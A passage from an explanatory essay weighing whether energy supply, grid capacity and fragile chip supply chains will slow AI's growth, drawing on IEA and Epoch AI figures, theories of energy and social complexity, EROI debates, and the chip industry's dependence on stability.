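# Stability and energy as constraints on advanced technology and on the growth of AI

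## The argument and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on heavy industry. Companies train and run AI models on specialised chips, which they keep in data centres (buildings or campuses full of servers) and supply with electricity around the clock. The chips come from supply chains that cross many borders, and the electricity comes from power stations and grids that took decades to build. Several writers therefore forecast that if the supply chains break or energy runs short, AI will advance more slowly than its developers expect, or will stop advancing.

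The forecast has more than one origin. *The great energy descent (short version)* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good, grew out of worry about fossil fuels. It gives odds of more than 85% that the energy available to the world will go into lasting decline within the next few decades, and suggests that in some scenarios this would prevent AI's development. *Limits to AI Growth* (2025) starts from the AI industry and from scaling, the practice of improving AI with more computing power, more data and larger models. It argues that companies' responses to outside limits sustain scaling only for a time, push the damage onto society and the environment, and risk an "overshoot and collapse". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, is much less pessimistic. It expects neither energy nor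 chip production to stop the growth of the largest training runs before 2030, provided that investment continues.

### The argument in steps

Reduced to its parts, the pessimistic case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced technology needs supply chains that stay stable.
2. It needs energy inputs that grow.
3. AI is an extreme case of both needs.
4. Stability or energy will fall short.
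5. So AI progress will slow or stop.

Almost everyone accepts that chip making needs long supply chains, but how much disorder those chains can absorb is a separate question. The evidence on it comes from where chips are made and how the industry came through earlier shocks. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the industry could not quickly replace one that it lost.

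The premise that growing energy is necessary is less certain than it sounds. Ostrovsky (2026) points out in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, that US electricity generation has not increased in decades. American companies built most of the modern internet over the same period. This does not refute the premise, because the US also imported goods made using energy elsewhere. But it means the premise needs support from theories of energy and social complexity and from the worldwide record.

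Whether AI is an extreme case depends on how fast its electricity use is growing and how much efficiency gains offset that growth. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), found that the energy needed for a given AI task has lately fallen at least tenfold each year. Even so, electricity consumption at AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025.

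Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise, and part of it arises because people use "energy" to mean different things. Writers on depletion mostly mean oil, while data centres need electricity at a particular site by a particular date. A commenter on the LessWrong question *What is the probability that future AI development will be seriously delayed* objects that oil is mainly a transport fuel and is rarely used to generate electricity. The objection is fair but incomplete, because the trucks and ships that carry parts for solar panels, turbines and servers burn oil.

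A deeper disagreement is about prices. David Denkenberger, co-founder of the food-resilience group ALLFED, argues that once a substitute for fossil fuels is on the market, the enormous economic incentive will bring it to scale. *The great energy descent (short version)* replies that energy prices cannot rise far enough to pay for this, because a recession follows when energy spending reaches about 10% of economic output. Anyone who agrees with Denkenberger will see today's shortages as temporary. For AI in this decade, the more direct evidence is the wait for grid connections, the ways around that wait, and how power compares with the other inputs to computing.

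The conclusion also depends on how computing power affects progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the computing capacity that the available infrastructure can support from the capacity that a given AI ability requires. Better algorithms reduce the capacity required, so a hardware shortfall slows progress only to the extent that algorithms fail to make up for it.

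*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) is a rare attempt to put numbers on steps like these. It estimates the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will do most human work for under $25 an hour by 2043. The paper gives a 46% chance that the world massively scales up the production of chips and power. It gives a 70% chance that wars do not derail the effort, 90% for pandemics and 95% for severe depressions. The product of these four chances is about 28%. Stability and supply therefore lower the estimate by a factor of less than four, and most of the fall below 1% comes from other steps, including a 16% chance that running costs drop far enough. Energy also affects that step, since the paper rates current hardware as about 100,000 times less energy-efficient than the brain. The estimate only covers the years to 2043, so it is compatible with a high chance of such AGI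 by 2060.

### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, measured in watt-hours. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Measuring electricity* gives the example of a 40-watt bulb, which uses 200 watt-hours in five hours. For AI, power is usually given in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts, and energy in terawatt-hours (TWh). One terawatt-hour is the energy used by equipment drawing one gigawatt for 1,000 hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a steady gigawatt comes to 8.76 TWh a year. According to the IEA, the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of about 55 GW.

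The distinction matters because a region can generate plenty of energy over a year and still be short of power on its hottest afternoon.

ISO New England's *Capacity vs. Energy* defines a power station's capacity as the most power its generator can physically produce. A data centre's IT power capacity is the most power its computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other losses. Average use is lower because some machines are idle or under maintenance. But builders cannot plan for the average, because chips in a training run work in step and their demand jumps together in short spikes far above the usual level. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) notes that a site therefore needs enough supply for the spikes, which leaves part of its secured grid capacity unused.

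A chip's own rating, meanwhile, understates the power it needs. Epoch AI splits the overhead into three factors, for a site at peak operation with servers built around Nvidia's GB200 chips:

- The rest of the server, such as ordinary processors, storage and the links between chips, multiplies the chips' power by 1.53.
- Network switches and management machines outside the servers multiply it by a further 1.14.
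- Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by 1.4.

The product is 2.44, so a site with 1,000 watts of AI chips needs about 2,440 watts in total. The last factor, power usage effectiveness (PUE), varies between operators. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the few companies, such as Google and Amazon, that own very large data centres) and 1.4 for most others.

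Epoch AI tracks 96 AI data centres with a combined IT capacity of 15.1 GW. Cooling and other overhead bring the total to 19.6 GW. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, so the sites actually draw about 12 to 16 GW, or roughly 100 to 140 TWh over a year. Multiplying 19.6 GW by the hours in a year would give 172 TWh, which is too high by at least a quarter. News reports about data centres often give a figure in gigawatts without saying whether it is IT capacity, total capacity or average consumption.

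### From watts to compute

In AI, "compute" means the calculations available to train and run models. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model for users. Ostrovsky estimates that training a recent leading model takes around 10²⁶ operations and one chatbot answer takes around 10¹⁴. On those figures, a trillion answers, or a thousand for each of a billion users, use as much compute as the training run. ChatGPT alone has about a billion users, so inference is a significant part of the demand for power.

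Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI uses a peak speed for the H100 of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, the format most leading training runs use. At that speed, a single H100 would take about 1,600 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

The best-documented conversion from power to compute is for OpenAI. Friar (2026), the company's chief financial officer, disclosed in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that it had 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converted those figures into chip counts, using the specifications of Nvidia's main products and assumptions about the mix that OpenAI rented. It estimated about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at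 the end of 2025. Dividing 1.9 GW by that number gives roughly 1.1 kilowatts (kW) per H100-equivalent. The table compares this figure with those for earlier years and for three large sites that Epoch AI has measured separately.

| Fleet or site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Power for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2023 | 0.2 GW | 100,000 | 2.0 kW |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 0.6 GW | 400,000 | 1.5 kW |
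| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,700,000 | 1.1 kW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1.04 GW | 818,000 | 1.3 kW |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 0.95 GW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 kW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 0.82 GW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 kW |

OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years while its power grew about 9.5-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt. The 2023 figures are heavily rounded, so the exact ratio is unreliable. New Carlisle uses more power per unit of compute than the other two sites because Amazon fills it with its own Trainium2 chips, which are cheap but less energy-efficient than Nvidia's latest. Converting a forecast of gigawatts into a forecast of compute therefore requires an assumption about the chips.

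The 1.1 kW figure also depends on Epoch AI's assumption that OpenAI's disclosure referred to IT power, as is usual in the industry. If Friar meant the power of whole facilities, the compute estimate falls by up to 30%, to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and the power for each rises to about 1.6 kW.

### What makes a constraint binding

A data centre needs power, chips and money together, and a surplus of one cannot stand in for a lack of another. The number of chips that a company can run is therefore the smallest of three quantities:

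**chips running = the smallest of (power ÷ power per chip), (chips available) and (money ÷ cost per chip)**

The binding constraint is the input that corresponds to the smallest quantity. Only more of that input raises output now. Similarly, extra nitrogen fertiliser does not help a field that lacks phosphorus.

A hypothetical company has 90 megawatts (1 MW is a million watts) of power, 80,000 chips on order and $4 billion to spend. Each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, needs 1.5 kW and costs $40,000 installed.

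- Power allows 90,000 kW ÷ 1.5 kW = 60,000 chips.
- The order allows 80,000 chips.
- The money allows $4 billion ÷ $40,000 = 100,000 chips.

The company can run only 60,000 chips because power is the binding constraint. If it takes delivery of the whole order, 20,000 chips will sit unused in a warehouse. Ordering another 10,000 would just add to the unused chips, and a larger budget would help only if it could buy more electricity.

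If the utility now offers another 15 MW, the company can run 70,000 chips, and with another 30 MW it can run all 80,000 it ordered. Beyond that, the supply of chips is the constraint. If the utility offered 60 MW, for a total of 150, there would be enough power for 100,000 chips, but the company would still run 80,000, and the last 30 MW would go unused until the supplier delivered more. A visitor could therefore correctly report an energy crisis before the new connection, and another could correctly report a chip shortage a few months later.

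Greater efficiency reduces the power each chip needs, so the same supply can run more chips. If new chips of the same speed need 1.2 kW each instead of 1.5 kW, the original 90 MW can run 75,000 of them. The company would need another 22.5 MW to run that many of the old chips.

The formula treats its three inputs as fixed, which is true over a few weeks, but over a few years money can buy power. Suppose the company builds its own gas generators and the cost per chip rises to $44,000. Its $4 billion then covers about 91,000 chips, still more than the 80,000 it has on order, so it can afford to remove the power constraint. For real projects, Epoch AI estimates a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networks. At 1.1 kW for each H100-equivalent, the total is about $42,000 per chip, close to the $44,000 assumed above.

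It also matters whose power goes into the formula. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) compares AI's output in 2024, about 125 tokens (word fragments) per person per day, with the 44,500 that the energy supply could in principle have supported, and concludes that the deployment of hardware was the binding constraint. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* calls energy the dominant constraint, because grid connections and transformers often fix the size of a site before any hardware arrives. Both findings can hold, since the first is based on a whole system's energy divided by the energy per token, and the second on the power a developer can get through a particular substation. Ranking power, chips and money as constraints in 2026 requires evidence on all three at once.

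Industry statements need the same care. Friar writes that compute is the scarcest resource in AI and that more of it would have brought OpenAI customers and revenue faster. An executive whose company is raising money for data centres has reason to say so, though revenue did track compute closely over those years. Even if compute was the binding constraint on OpenAI's sales, Friar's statement doesn't identify which input limited the compute.

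### Four effects that people call limits

If power does constrain growth somewhere, people call this a "limit", a word that covers four different outcomes: a ceiling that growth cannot pass, a delay, a higher cost, and a move to another place.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when the world's energy demand would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Demand is 633 exajoules a year (an exajoule is about 278 TWh) and the Earth receives about 5.5 million exajoules of sunlight a year, so demand can grow by a factor of roughly 8,650 before it reaches that limit. At a steady exponential growth rate, the time this takes is the natural logarithm of that factor, about 9.07, divided by the rate. It would take around 300 years at 3% a year and 60 years at 15%, the rate they think AI could bring about.

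The shorter figure is too short because it applies AI's growth rate to all the energy that humanity uses. If growth of 15% a year is applied only to the 485 TWh that data centres consumed in 2025, the date is about a century away. Waste heat sets another limit, because energy from fusion or fossil fuels ends up warming the planet, and efficiency gains can't remove that limit while total energy use keeps growing. Both limits are real, but they have no bearing on whether a developer in Virginia gets a grid connection in 2028.

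A shortage can delay the growth of AI without setting a lasting limit on it. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor, became scarce over the winter of 2025–26, and the IEA expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. This and other bottlenecks have made the agency's more aggressive near-term projections less likely. But the same shortages draw investment into chip and equipment factories, which is one reason the IEA sees a possibility of even higher electricity demand after 2030.

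How long a delay lasts depends mostly on how fast capacity grows once it has become the constraint. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* supposes, for illustration, that superintelligence needs 100 times the compute of AGI and that physical capacity grows at a rate of 0.25 a year. With no spare capacity at the start, a hundredfold increase at that rate takes about 18 years. But Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and at that pace the same increase takes a little over four years. Neither rate is a prediction, but a four-year delay would lead to very different policies from an 18-year one, and knowing that a bottleneck exists is not enough to tell which to expect.

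Some American developers who do not want to wait for a grid connection are building gas-fired generators on site. The IEA finds that supplying a data centre reliably this way takes 30–70% more generating equipment than meeting the demand alone would require. Developers accept this higher cost in the hope of avoiding a delay, so it is not proof that building has stopped. Ostrovsky reports that xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days. But turbines are also scarce, and the IEA doubts that on-site generation is faster for the industry as a whole. Where it is not faster, developers will face both the higher cost and a delay.

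A data center's annual electricity bill is also small compared with the cost of building it. A site with 1 GW of IT capacity and 30% overhead, running at 70% of its maximum, uses about 8 TWh a year. At the average US price of roughly $0.15 to $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs $1.2 to $1.6 billion, while building and equipping the site costs about $38 billion. If the price of electricity doubled, the owner would pay an extra 3–4% of that $38 billion each year. A household would feel a doubling far more, which is one reason why rising electricity bills are weak evidence that AI companies are running out of power they can afford.

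A constraint can cause **a move**, in which computing is built somewhere else. In May 2025 almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that this lead is fragile, as grid capacity, permits and political opposition increasingly limit construction there while Gulf states offer developers energy and capital. If the clusters go to the Gulf, America's share will fall but the world's total might not. A move can also cover a shorter distance. The largest US power plant generates about 7 GW and a leading training run could need 10 GW by the end of the decade, but Ostrovsky expects companies to link several data centres with fibre-optic cable and train across all of them.

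Moving data centres also matters to the stability half of the argument. The IEA reports that attackers have already targeted data centres in conflict zones, and that the energy crisis tied to the conflict in the Middle East may affect where companies build. A developer who leaves a congested American grid for the Gulf gets power sooner but takes on a greater risk of war.

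## Whether more complex technology needs ever more energy

Anthropologists, ecologists and physicists have defended versions of the claim that advanced technology needs ever more energy since the 1940s. Some hold that a complex society must use a lot of energy, while others make the much stronger claim that its energy use must keep rising. Writers on collapse often offer evidence for the weaker claim as if it supported the stronger one.

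### Energy and social complexity

Leslie White, an American anthropologist, proposed in 1943 that, other things being equal, a culture develops in proportion to the energy it harnesses per person each year. The idea suited an optimistic period. Shin (2018), in *Energy/Culture*, describes a ceremony in 1936 at which the writer Lewis Mumford spoke on "Power and Culture" and President Roosevelt pressed a button to start the first generator at Boulder Dam. White also put his law into a formula, which Wikipedia's *White's law* gives as:

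**C = E × T**

C is the degree of cultural development, E is energy per person per year, and T is the efficiency of the tools that use it. If the tools become twice as efficient and E stays the same, C doubles, so White's formula does not imply that cultural development needs ever more energy.

The historical record fits the law only loosely. Brown (2026), on a blog about White's school of anthropology, quotes the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins's objection that energy per head did not rise in the Neolithic, when people took up farming. Early farmers, like hunters, worked mostly with their own muscles. Farming fed more people on the same land, so total energy rose and villages grew, but energy per person barely changed. The ecologist Howard Odum took a softer position than White. According to *Culture and Energy Usage*, he treated the gross amount of energy as a starting point and thought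 it mattered more whether a society's feedback loops directed that energy into useful work.

Joseph Tainter, an anthropologist known for his work on collapse, reverses the usual order of cause and effect. Tainter (2006), in *Social complexity and sustainability*, argues that people do not become complex because they have energy to spare. They add specialists, rules, institutions and machines to solve problems, and then have to find a way to pay for them. The process has four steps:

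1. A problem arises, such as an invasion or a food shortage, and a more complex arrangement solves it.
2. The new arrangement needs upkeep, which costs energy, labour, money or time.
3. People use the cheapest solutions first, so later problems cost more to solve and each extra unit of effort brings a smaller benefit.
4. The society finds new resources to cover the cost, simplifies itself, or becomes weak enough to collapse.

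New energy can then support further complexity, which brings new problems, and the process starts again. Tainter (2011) concludes in *Energy, complexity, and sustainability* that conservation alone cannot make a society sustainable, because its next problems will force it to use more resources.

American dairy farming is an example of diminishing returns. Between 1850 and 1910 farmers extended milking into the winter, improved the feed and kept their barns cleaner. Each cow gave 50% more milk, but output per unit of labour fell by 17.5%, so the labour spent on each cow must have risen by about 80%. Tainter found a similar pattern in energy supply. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* quotes figures from his 1988 book showing that a dollar invested in American energy production yielded 2.25 million British thermal units in 1960 and 1.845 million in 1976, after adjusting for inflation. Most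 of that 18% fall came after 1970, in a period that includes the 1973 oil shock, so the series is weak evidence for a general law.

Tainter's historical cases had different outcomes. Rome raised taxes to pay for a larger army and administration until farmers abandoned land. The Byzantine Empire, which had lost its richest provinces to Arab armies, simplified its army and administration in the seventh century. It cut military pay, gave soldiers land in return for hereditary service and merged civil administration into the army. From about 840 the empire nearly doubled in size. The states of early modern Europe became steadily more complex, and sustained that complexity first with the produce of colonies and later with fossil fuels.

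Byzantium shows that a society can simplify on purpose and survive, though literacy and city life shrank in the process. A chip industry could hardly do the same and keep making chips. A stronger objection to the premise is that added complexity sometimes reduces the resources needed, as Tainter himself points out. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, which made coal cheaper and so made the engines cheaper to run. Precision weapons made the US military more complex but let it use less ammunition. Tainter considers such cases rare, but he counts the Information Revolution among them. His theory predicts a persistent pressure to use more resources, some of them labour or money rather than energy, and it gives no rate at which energy use must grow.

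### The energy cost of energy

Charles Hall, an American ecologist, and his colleagues ask how much of its energy a society has to spend on getting more. Energy return on investment (EROI) is the energy that a source delivers divided by the energy that people spend to obtain it. If an oil field delivers ten barrels for every barrel's worth of energy that goes into drilling and pumping, its EROI is 10 and nine barrels are left for everything else. In general:

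**net energy share = (energy delivered − energy spent) ÷ energy delivered = 1 − 1/EROI**

| EROI | Share left for the rest of society | Gross output needed for 100 units of net energy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 102 |
| 10 | 90% | 111 |
| 5 | 80% | 125 |
| 2 | 50% | 200 |

A fall in EROI from 50 to 10 reduces the share of energy available to society by only eight percentage points, while a fall from 5 to 2 reduces it by thirty. The steep drop at low values is sometimes called the net energy cliff. David Murphy, in *The Energy Return on Investment threshold*, concludes that changes in EROI well above 8 have little effect on how much net energy society receives.

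The minimum EROI for a working society must be well above 1, because crude oil has to be refined and delivered before it can power a truck. In *What is the Minimum EROI that a Sustainable Society Must Have?*, Hall, Balogh and Murphy (2009) included the energy needed for these steps and for maintaining vehicles and roads, and arrived at a minimum of about 3 at the well. Later work by the same group set higher thresholds for a richer society. Energy Skeptic's *How much net energy return required to prevent collapse?* reproduces a pyramid in which growing food needs an EROI of 5, health care 12 and the arts 14. The caption describes some of the values as "increasingly speculative".

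The higher thresholds are hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. An EROI of 12 leaves 92% of the energy for other uses, and an EROI of 8 leaves 87.5%. It isn't clear why a country would lose its hospitals over a difference of four percentage points. These figures are for energy at the well, and much less reaches a hospital after refining, delivery and engine losses. But those losses take roughly the same proportion of the energy whether the EROI at the well is 8 or 12.

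In *Energy, EROI and quality of life*, Lambert, Hall and colleagues compared countries and found that energy per person and EROI were both strongly correlated with measures such as literacy, child nutrition and access to clean water. Rich countries can afford both energy and schools, so the correlation does not show that a lower EROI would make people worse off. They also found that above 150 gigajoules (GJ) per person a year, or an EROI of 20, more energy was not associated with further improvement.

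### Why estimates for solar and wind disagree

The thresholds matter mainly because some argue that solar and wind power cannot meet them. Published estimates for solar panels range from below 1, which would mean that panels never repay the energy spent on them, to more than 20. Weißbach and colleagues (2013) estimated 3.9 for solar power in Germany (1.6 with storage) and 16 for wind (3.9 with storage). Ferroni and Hopkirk (2016) calculated 0.8 for solar panels in Switzerland. Raugei and colleagues (2017) replied that this was about ten times too low because the calculation used outdated data and counted some inputs twice.

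More favourable figures come from the energy payback time, which is how long a system takes to generate as much energy as its manufacture used. EROI is the system's lifetime divided by its payback time. Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute, puts the payback time of a modern rooftop system in Europe at about a year, so a system that lasts 20 years or more has an EROI of at least 20. For wind, Kubiszewski, Cleveland and Endres (2010) found an average EROI of about 25 across published studies and 20 for operating turbines.

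Much of the disagreement comes from what analysts include in the calculation. One analyst counts the panel and its frame, and another adds labour, insurance and enough batteries to cover a dark week. The second method is reasonable for an isolated system but underrates a panel connected to a grid with other sources. Analysts also differ on whether to count a unit of electricity as one unit of energy or as the roughly three units of fuel that a thermal power station would have burned to make it, and that choice alone can triple the result. Using old data lowers the result, since manufacturers now use much less silicon and energy per panel.

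Comparing any of these numbers with Hall's minimum for oil is also misleading, because an electric motor turns most of its energy into motion, while a petrol engine wastes most of it. If solar and wind really return 10 to 25 times the energy invested in them, they leave 90–96% of their output for other uses. Storage lowers that share, but the share would fall steeply only if a grid depended heavily on storage.

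### Accumulated wealth and physical limits

Timothy Garrett, an atmospheric scientist, proposes a much tighter link between energy and the economy. He and his co-authors add up the world's inflation-adjusted output over all of history and call the total W. Garrett, Grasselli and Keen (2020), in *Past world economic production constrains current energy demands*, found that the world's rate of energy use, E, stayed in a nearly constant ratio to this total from 1980 to 2017:

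**E = λ × W, where λ is about 5.9 gigawatts per trillion 2010 dollars**

Their explanation is that past production created the buildings, roads, machines and population that need energy today. Garrett, Grasselli and Keen (2022), in *Lotka's wheel and the long arm of history*, extended the record to the 50 years after 1970 and found about one exajoule of annual energy use for every $5.5 trillion (in 2019 dollars) of accumulated output.

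If the relation is a law, energy use must rise by λ × Y each year, even when the economy does not grow, because each year's output, Y, is added to W. No other theory of this kind comes as close to implying that civilisation needs ever-growing energy. Yet in the 2020 paper, Garrett and colleagues also describe a steady-state economy that devotes all its production to upkeep, and they expect its energy use to stay at its current level. The two claims are consistent only if upkeep adds nothing to W, but the W they calculate permanently includes all economic output, much of which is upkeep or, like a haircut, is used up at once.

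Cullenward and colleagues disputed an early version of the theory in *Psychohistory revisited* (2011). One weakness is that W, as a running total of output, can never fall, but the world's energy use fell in 2009 and 2020. Another appears when the relation is used to predict growth in energy demand. With demand at 633 exajoules a year, W should be about $3,500 trillion. World output of roughly $100 trillion a year would then raise W, and therefore energy demand, by about 2.9% a year. Energy demand has actually grown by an average of 1.9% a year since 2000, although the predicted rate would have been lower at the start of that period.

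Garrett and colleagues reply that the ratio held while both quantities more than doubled, and that they found no similar constant for yearly output or physical capital. This makes pure coincidence less likely. Still, there is only one world economy to observe, and for most of those 50 years it was growing steadily on fossil fuels. In such conditions, many slow-moving totals will rise together, whether or not one causes another to rise.

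Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, argues that energy use cannot keep growing for long in any case. His essay *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011) uses a growth rate of 2.3% a year because that rate multiplies energy use about tenfold in a century (1.023¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.7). Demand would then take about 400 years to reach the sunlight limit that Nachtrieb and Smith calculated, and waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable around the same time.

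Murphy also doubts that the economy could grow forever on a fixed supply of energy. If it did, energy would shrink as a share of spending until one buyer could purchase the world's whole supply for a trivial sum. Since everything else depends on energy, he thinks sellers would raise the price long before then, and growth would stop. Economists can accept the point about price and still expect the value of output to rise through better designs, medicines or software. The dispute matters a great deal over several centuries, but over the next few decades what matters is whether output has been growing faster than energy use.

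### Growth in output without matching growth in energy

Economists call decoupling relative if energy use grows more slowly than economic output, and absolute if energy use falls while output grows. According to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), global energy demand has grown by an average of 1.9% a year since 2000, and economic output by 3.3%. Over 25 years, those rates multiply output by about 2.25 and energy demand by 1.6, so each dollar of output needs almost 30% less energy than at the start. This decoupling is relative, and imports cannot explain it because the figures cover the whole world.

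In the advanced economies, energy use per person peaked in the mid-2000s and has since fallen by 15%, while output per person has risen by a quarter. This decoupling is absolute, at least per person, but some of it could be due to imports of goods that other countries used energy to make.

For trade to account for the whole fall in energy use per person from its peak, the energy embodied in net imports would have to have grown since the mid-2000s by about 18% of what these countries now use at home. For energy use to have kept pace with output, that increase would have to be about 47%. Hannah Ritchie (2021), at the research site Our World in Data, found that a number of countries had decoupled growth from energy use even after adjusting for goods made abroad, so imports explain only part of the decline.

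A better objection is that much of the saving in primary energy comes from reducing conversion losses. When a wind farm replaces a coal plant that loses two-thirds of its heat, recorded primary energy use falls sharply even if customers use the same amount of electricity. Such gains are real, but conversion losses can't fall below zero, so this source of decoupling will eventually run out. Haberl and colleagues (2020) reviewed 835 studies of decoupling and found that economies had not commonly decoupled from useful exergy, the portion of energy that does physical work after conversion losses.

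The evidence also comes mostly from countries that were already rich. In emerging economies, higher incomes still lead people to buy more cars, air conditioners and steel, and energy demand continues to rise. Under today's policies, the IEA expects demand to grow by about 13% in those countries by 2035 and to decline in advanced economies.

### How AI-driven growth would affect energy demand

AI could weaken decoupling without using much energy itself. If it makes workers more productive, people will earn more and spend part of the money on goods and travel that need energy. The IEA has estimated the size of this effect, using economic modelling by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The calculation runs as follows:

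1. The OECD took experimental evidence on how much AI helps people with particular tasks.
2. It converted this into productivity gains for each sector, depending on a country's mix of industries and how fast its firms adopt AI.
3. It traced the gains through supply chains and trade, and found that AI could raise world output in 2035 by 1.3–3.8% above the baseline.
4. The IEA put the extra output into its energy models for each major economy.

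The result is a 0.9–2.6% increase in world energy demand in 2035, or 6 to 19 exajoules. The lower figure is comparable to the United Kingdom's annual energy use and the higher to Japan's. The IEA's executive summary gives the range as 1–4%, which differs from the detailed chapter. The IEA does not explain the difference, but 1–4% matches the range for output after rounding.

By these figures, each extra 1% of output adds about 0.7% to energy demand. The increase in demand is smaller because most of the modeled gains are in services and in rich countries, where extra income adds relatively little energy use. At the high end, AI-driven growth would just cancel the expected decline in energy demand in the advanced economies. In emerging economies, demand would grow 16% by 2035 instead of 13%.

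The indirect effect is larger than the extra electricity that data centres will need. The IEA expects their consumption to rise from about 500 TWh to between 700 and 1,700 TWh in 2035, an increase of 0.7 to 4.3 exajoules. It also estimates that wide use of existing AI applications in industry, buildings and transport could save about 14 exajoules. The IEA warns against adding these numbers together because they differ widely in scope and reliability. It treats the growth estimate as exploratory and leaves it out of its main scenarios.

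The IEA's estimate of 1–4% also assumes that AI improves along current trends and that businesses adopt it at a medium pace, which would make it a useful but fairly ordinary technology. The IEA also cites Acemoglu (2024), who expects AI to add no more than 1.6% to output over ten years, and scenarios by Korinek and Suh (2024) in which output grows by 18% a year after AGI arrives. If the ratio of 0.7 still held at that growth rate, energy demand would double in less than six years. The ratio probably would not hold, because nobody could build power stations that quickly. Output would then have to grow more slowly or grow through something other than energy.

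### A large supply and a growing one

At Lambert and colleagues' saturation point of 150 GJ per person per year, about 8.2 billion people would use roughly 1,230 exajoules a year, almost twice what the world uses now. Doubling the energy supply would be a huge undertaking and would take about 30 years at 2.3% annual growth. But on this evidence, demand could then level off without loss of welfare, unless the population grew or new technologies created needs that the study did not measure.

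If EROI fell, a society would have to produce more energy even if its needs stayed the same. A fall in the average from 10 to 5, for example, would require a one-time increase of 12.5% in gross output to deliver the same net energy. Gross output would have to rise without limit only if EROI kept falling towards 1, and recent figures for solar and wind give little reason to expect that.

White and Hall therefore support the claim that complex technology needs a lot of energy, as does Lambert's comparison of countries. Tainter argues that the need also grows, but his argument depends on new problems continuing to arise and on societies finding no way to solve them that uses less energy. Garrett's relation implies growth year after year, but it rests on a single correlation. Murphy calculates that no civilisation could sustain such growth for more than a few centuries, which counts against the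 idea that growth is a permanent requirement.

For AI, the premise holds in a more limited form. A fixed stock of chips doing a fixed amount of work needs a constant amount of power. The industry's demand for power rises because companies add computing capacity faster than efficiency improves. A flat energy supply would therefore limit the industry's expansion before it threatened existing computing.

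## Whether chip making depends on a stable world

Adding computing capacity requires new chips as well as power. The argument that chip making depends on a stable world starts from four features of the industry. A chip passes through a long series of steps, each of which needs the output of the one before. One or two firms do nearly all the work at several of those steps. Much of their skill comes from the experience of their engineers and technicians and is hard to write down. Finally, a leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars, so companies build one only if they expect years of open trade and willing customers.

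Chip making also depends on skilled workers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips for other firms, postponed production at its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough people trained to install the equipment. It brought in technicians from Taiwan. TSMC was working in a rich country in peacetime and copying a process it already ran at home. A rival trying to replace TSMC after a war would have a much harder job.

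### The arithmetic of a long chain

Suppose that a chip needs 50 steps, and that each step has a 99% chance of getting through a year without an interruption serious enough to stop the next. If the interruptions are independent of one another, the chance that the whole chain gets through the year is the product of the 50 chances:

**0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605, or about 60%**

Each step fails only once a century on average, yet the chain stops in two years out of five.

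This assumes that every step has a single supplier and that nobody keeps stocks. If each firm holds enough material to outlast nine in ten interruptions, the yearly chance of a stoppage at any one step falls from 1% to 0.1%. A second supplier that can meet all the demand helps even more, because the step then stops only if both suppliers fail.

| Arrangement at every step | Chance that a step stops in a year | Chance that the chain runs all year |
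|---|---|---|
| One supplier, no stocks | 1% | 60% |
| One supplier, stocks that outlast nine interruptions in ten | 0.1% | 95% |
| Two independent suppliers | 0.01% | 99.5% |
| Two suppliers, with half of each one's interruptions hitting both | 0.5% | 78% |

Two suppliers give much less protection if they ship through the same strait or sit on the same geological fault, because one event can stop both. Protecting the wrong step also does little good. If 49 steps never fail and the remaining one is 90% dependable, the whole chain is 90% dependable, and spending more on the other 49 won't improve it.

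The world's chip output does not collapse in two years out of five, so the 60% figure alone cannot describe the real industry. The calculation also treats each step as either working or stopped, while most real shocks cut off part of a supply for part of a year. The effect on chip output depends on how large the loss is, how long it lasts, and whether the affected step has stocks or a substitute.

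### From quartz to data centre

An AI processor begins as silicon, which wafer makers melt at more than 1,400°C in crucibles of very pure quartz. Most of that quartz comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. The finished wafers go to a chip factory, or fab, where lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto them with light, and other machines etch, coat and measure them. A leading-edge wafer goes through more than a thousand operations over about three months. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. It delivered 44 in 2024. The machines use mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German firms.

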